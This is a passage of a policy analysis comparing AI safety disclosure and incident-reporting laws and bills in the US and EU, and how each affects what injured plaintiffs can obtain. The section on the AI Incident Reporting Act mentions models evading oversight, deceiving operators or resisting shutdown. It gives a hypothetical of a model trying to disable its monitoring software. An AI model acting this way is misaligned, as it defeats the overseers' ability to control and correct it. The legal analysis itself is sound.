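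An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that developers could already register. The attorney general's new AI unit will also investigate potential harms from AI, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

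New York's law closely follows California's, so a plaintiff in New York will probably also be free to use whatever the developer publishes and to seek the rest in discovery. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would give more officials access to the reports without opening them to plaintiffs.

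Congress could override both state laws. A House draft in June proposed a three-year ban on certain state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which would stop states from making their own rules for developers on disclosing, auditing or reporting catastrophic risks. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals had become law when New York announced its enforcement unit in November.

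The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws alone, so ordinary negligence suits, and the discovery that comes with them, should survive it.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, including the results of their evaluations, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, run adversarial tests, and document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this group.

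A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the EU AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet the requirements another way. Under the code, signatories send the AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks around the time they release it, and keep supporting records for ten years. They must publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as California's law does, but also harmful manipulation, which is closer to what the injury suits allege.

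The Commission can impose fines under these rules from 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company deciding whether to leave something out, this is a far more serious threat than California's $1 million fine.

The AI Office must protect confidential information, so an injured person is unlikely to get the reports from it. American plaintiffs can ask the developer for its own copy in discovery, though a judge might take the European confidentiality rules into account. European claimants will depend mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered by a court, the court will presume that the product was defective. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have let injured people seek records about high-risk AI systems.

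### What platforms published when Europe made them

Europe has longer experience with requiring risk records from online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the risks their services create, including risks to children and to users' mental well-being. They must send the assessment to the European Commission, keep the supporting documents for at least three years, and publish a version of the assessment, from which they may remove confidential material. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

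Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other large platforms published their first risk assessments in late 2024. A typical report listed risks, rated them before and after the company's precautions, and described those precautions at length. Civil-society groups that reviewed the reports complained that they contained few figures, focused on what users post instead of how the platforms are designed, and offered little evidence that the precautions worked.

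Evidence from the Oakland trial supports the complaint about figures. Instagram's staff knew by 2023 how much more harmful content teenagers saw than adults did. A lawyer for the states suggested that nobody had published those figures before the trial. If so, they were not in Meta's public risk assessments for Instagram, though Meta might have included them in the confidential version.

The risk of American lawsuits could explain some of the vagueness, since a plaintiff anywhere can quote a published assessment. But journalists, advertisers and the regulators who can fine the companies also read these reports, so companies would have reasons to keep them vague even if nobody could sue. The first round of reports also came out before anyone knew what the Commission would accept.

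In July 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the shopping platform Temu had broken the law, partly because its assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. SB 53 gives California fewer grounds to object to a generic assessment. The state can punish a missing summary or a materially misleading statement, but the Act sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be.

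### Employees who know what the company did not write

Even if a company avoids written records, its employees can still reveal what they know. The jury in Grimshaw learned about Ford's crash tests partly from the testimony of Harley Copp, a former Ford executive.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that an employee who is punished for such a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the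 same action without the report. These provisions do not cover disclosures to journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers.

Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. Meta's lawyers softened slides before senior executives saw them, but SB 53 requires an employee's warning about a catastrophic risk to reach executives at that level. Executives who receive a warning can act on it, but they can no longer deny having heard it. Nothing in the Act prevents a plaintiff from requesting the warning in discovery.

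Employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In Europe, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026. A US Senate bill, S. 1792, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators, Congress or their own managers. According to CongressDocket, an unofficial site that tracks bills, these workers would complain first to the Department of Labor.

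A whistleblower can report a danger that nobody wrote down, but cannot supply the results of a test that the company never ran.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Some proposals would reward developers for disclosing risks rather than punish them for failing to do so. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one in the U.S. Senate, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It would protect developers from lawsuits over an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, had used the product to serve a client.

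To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, testing, limits and safeguards. It must also publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and tell professionals about known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The protection does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

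A developer has 30 days to update these documents after discovering a new and material way its product can fail. Suppose it learns on 1 March that its medical model confuses milligrams with micrograms. A patient who receives an overdose on 20 March because of this fault could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless. If the developer still has not disclosed the fault by May, and this causes a second overdose, it loses its immunity for that harm.

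The 30 days begin only when the developer "discovers" the fault. A developer that tests less will discover fewer faults, so the bill creates the same problem as the "actual knowledge" standard in children's privacy law. The exception for recklessness would apply only to the worst cases.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis' office, argues that current rules expose developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* predicts that industry lobbyists will seek broader rights to redact and that public-interest groups will want faster disclosure.

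The bill could keep evidence from injured patients even though it does not make any document privileged, because a lawsuit that a judge dismisses early may never reach discovery. To defeat the immunity, a patient would need to show that the developer was reckless or had known about the fault for more than 30 days. Most of the evidence for either would be in the developer's files, and the bill does not guarantee that the patient can see them before the judge rules on immunity. Congress did not pass the bill by 1 December 2025, its proposed starting date.

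### Protecting outside researchers

Researchers outside a company can also study its products, and the company's lawyers have much less control over what those researchers write. But the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. One of the researchers, Damon McCoy, was later New Mexico's expert witness against Meta.

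In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre asked AI developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for doing good-faith safety research, provided they followed rules on disclosing what they found. Hundreds of people signed a letter in support. The usual objection is that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be testing it, so the proposal relies on the disclosure rules and would let independent reviewers judge who qualifies.

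This safe harbour would hide nothing from injured people and would probably help them, because researchers tend to publish their results and a developer that has been warned cannot easily claim ignorance later. A House bill would add a public system for such warnings, with a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

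Outside research cannot replace internal research, though. Outsiders can test how a chatbot answers, but they seldom have the data to follow its users for months.

### A privilege for AI incident reports

The nearest AI equivalent to the hospital privilege is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill by Nathaniel Moran dated June 2026. It would require certain developers to tell the Department of Commerce within seven days when they know or reasonably believe that a model has tried to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or resist shutdown. They would also have to report stolen models, dangerous new abilities, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm.

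In return, nobody could obtain the report in discovery, or use it as evidence, in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it. The same protection would cover any material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report.

Suppose a model that customers are using tries to switch off the software that monitors it. An engineer opens a repair ticket and attaches the logs, and the developer later sends the government a report on the cause. A plaintiff could still get the ticket and the logs, because the engineer created them to fix the problem, and could question the engineer under oath. The plaintiff could not get the report or any drafts made only for it.

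The "sole purpose" condition makes the protection for supporting material narrower than the hospital privilege, since the appeals court in the BayCare case refused to read such a condition into the 2005 patient safety law. In other ways the bill protects more, because it has no exception for evidence of a crime and would bar any government from using the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. California could not have built its case against OpenAI on such a report, though it could still have used information it obtained independently.

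The FRONTIER Act handles the same kind of information differently. The table compares the two bills with the state laws.

| Law or bill | Deadline for an incident report | Maximum penalty | Protection from use in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None in the Act |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably none, as in California |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | $1 million for each day | No general bar |
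| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | $2 million for each day | Report and material made solely for it |

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal reporting system modelled on those for cybersecurity, aviation and drug safety, and argues that confidentiality would encourage people to report. Evidence from hospitals and airlines offers some support for this, although their schemes usually protected people from punishment as well as lawsuits. Moran's bill would also make reporting compulsory, so the privilege would mainly affect how much a developer explains. That seems to matter, because the assessments required by the Digital Services Act have been bland.

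For an injured person, the report might be the only plain account of what went wrong. Developers could write short repair tickets and put the explanation only in the protected report, much as hospitals can keep two sets of records. The bill preserves liability that a plaintiff can prove from independent information, but this does little to help someone who does not know an incident occurred. The bill also exempts the reports from federal and state public-records laws.

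Schwarcz and colleagues would pair their proposed privilege for data-breach investigations with mandatory disclosure of facts, but Moran's bill has no such requirement. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act provide for annual summaries of incidents for the public or Congress, but these are anonymous, so a plaintiff could not tell from them which company to sue.

For now, the objection is weak for the kinds of injury suit AI developers mostly face. Moran's bill concerns national security and public safety, and a family suing over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager would rarely need a report about a stolen model. That could change, because the Secretary of Commerce could add other incidents involving serious harm to public safety.

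The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would protect the outside author of a safety assessment rather than the assessment itself. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers to assess their safety at least every six months. A verifier would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should make verifiers less afraid to criticise a developer, but it would also prevent most victims from suing a careless verifier.

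In each report, the verifier would have to list the weaknesses it found and recommend repairs. The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it was doing about them, and the verifier would then judge whether that was enough. Both would have to keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The government's copies would be exempt from federal public-records law, but the developer would have to publish a redacted version. The bill does not stop a plaintiff from seeking the redacted parts in discovery.

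Lawyers who handle data breaches try to keep this kind of list out of writing. A developer subject to the FRONTIER Act would have to write the list down, so its best protection in a later lawsuit would be to make the repairs.
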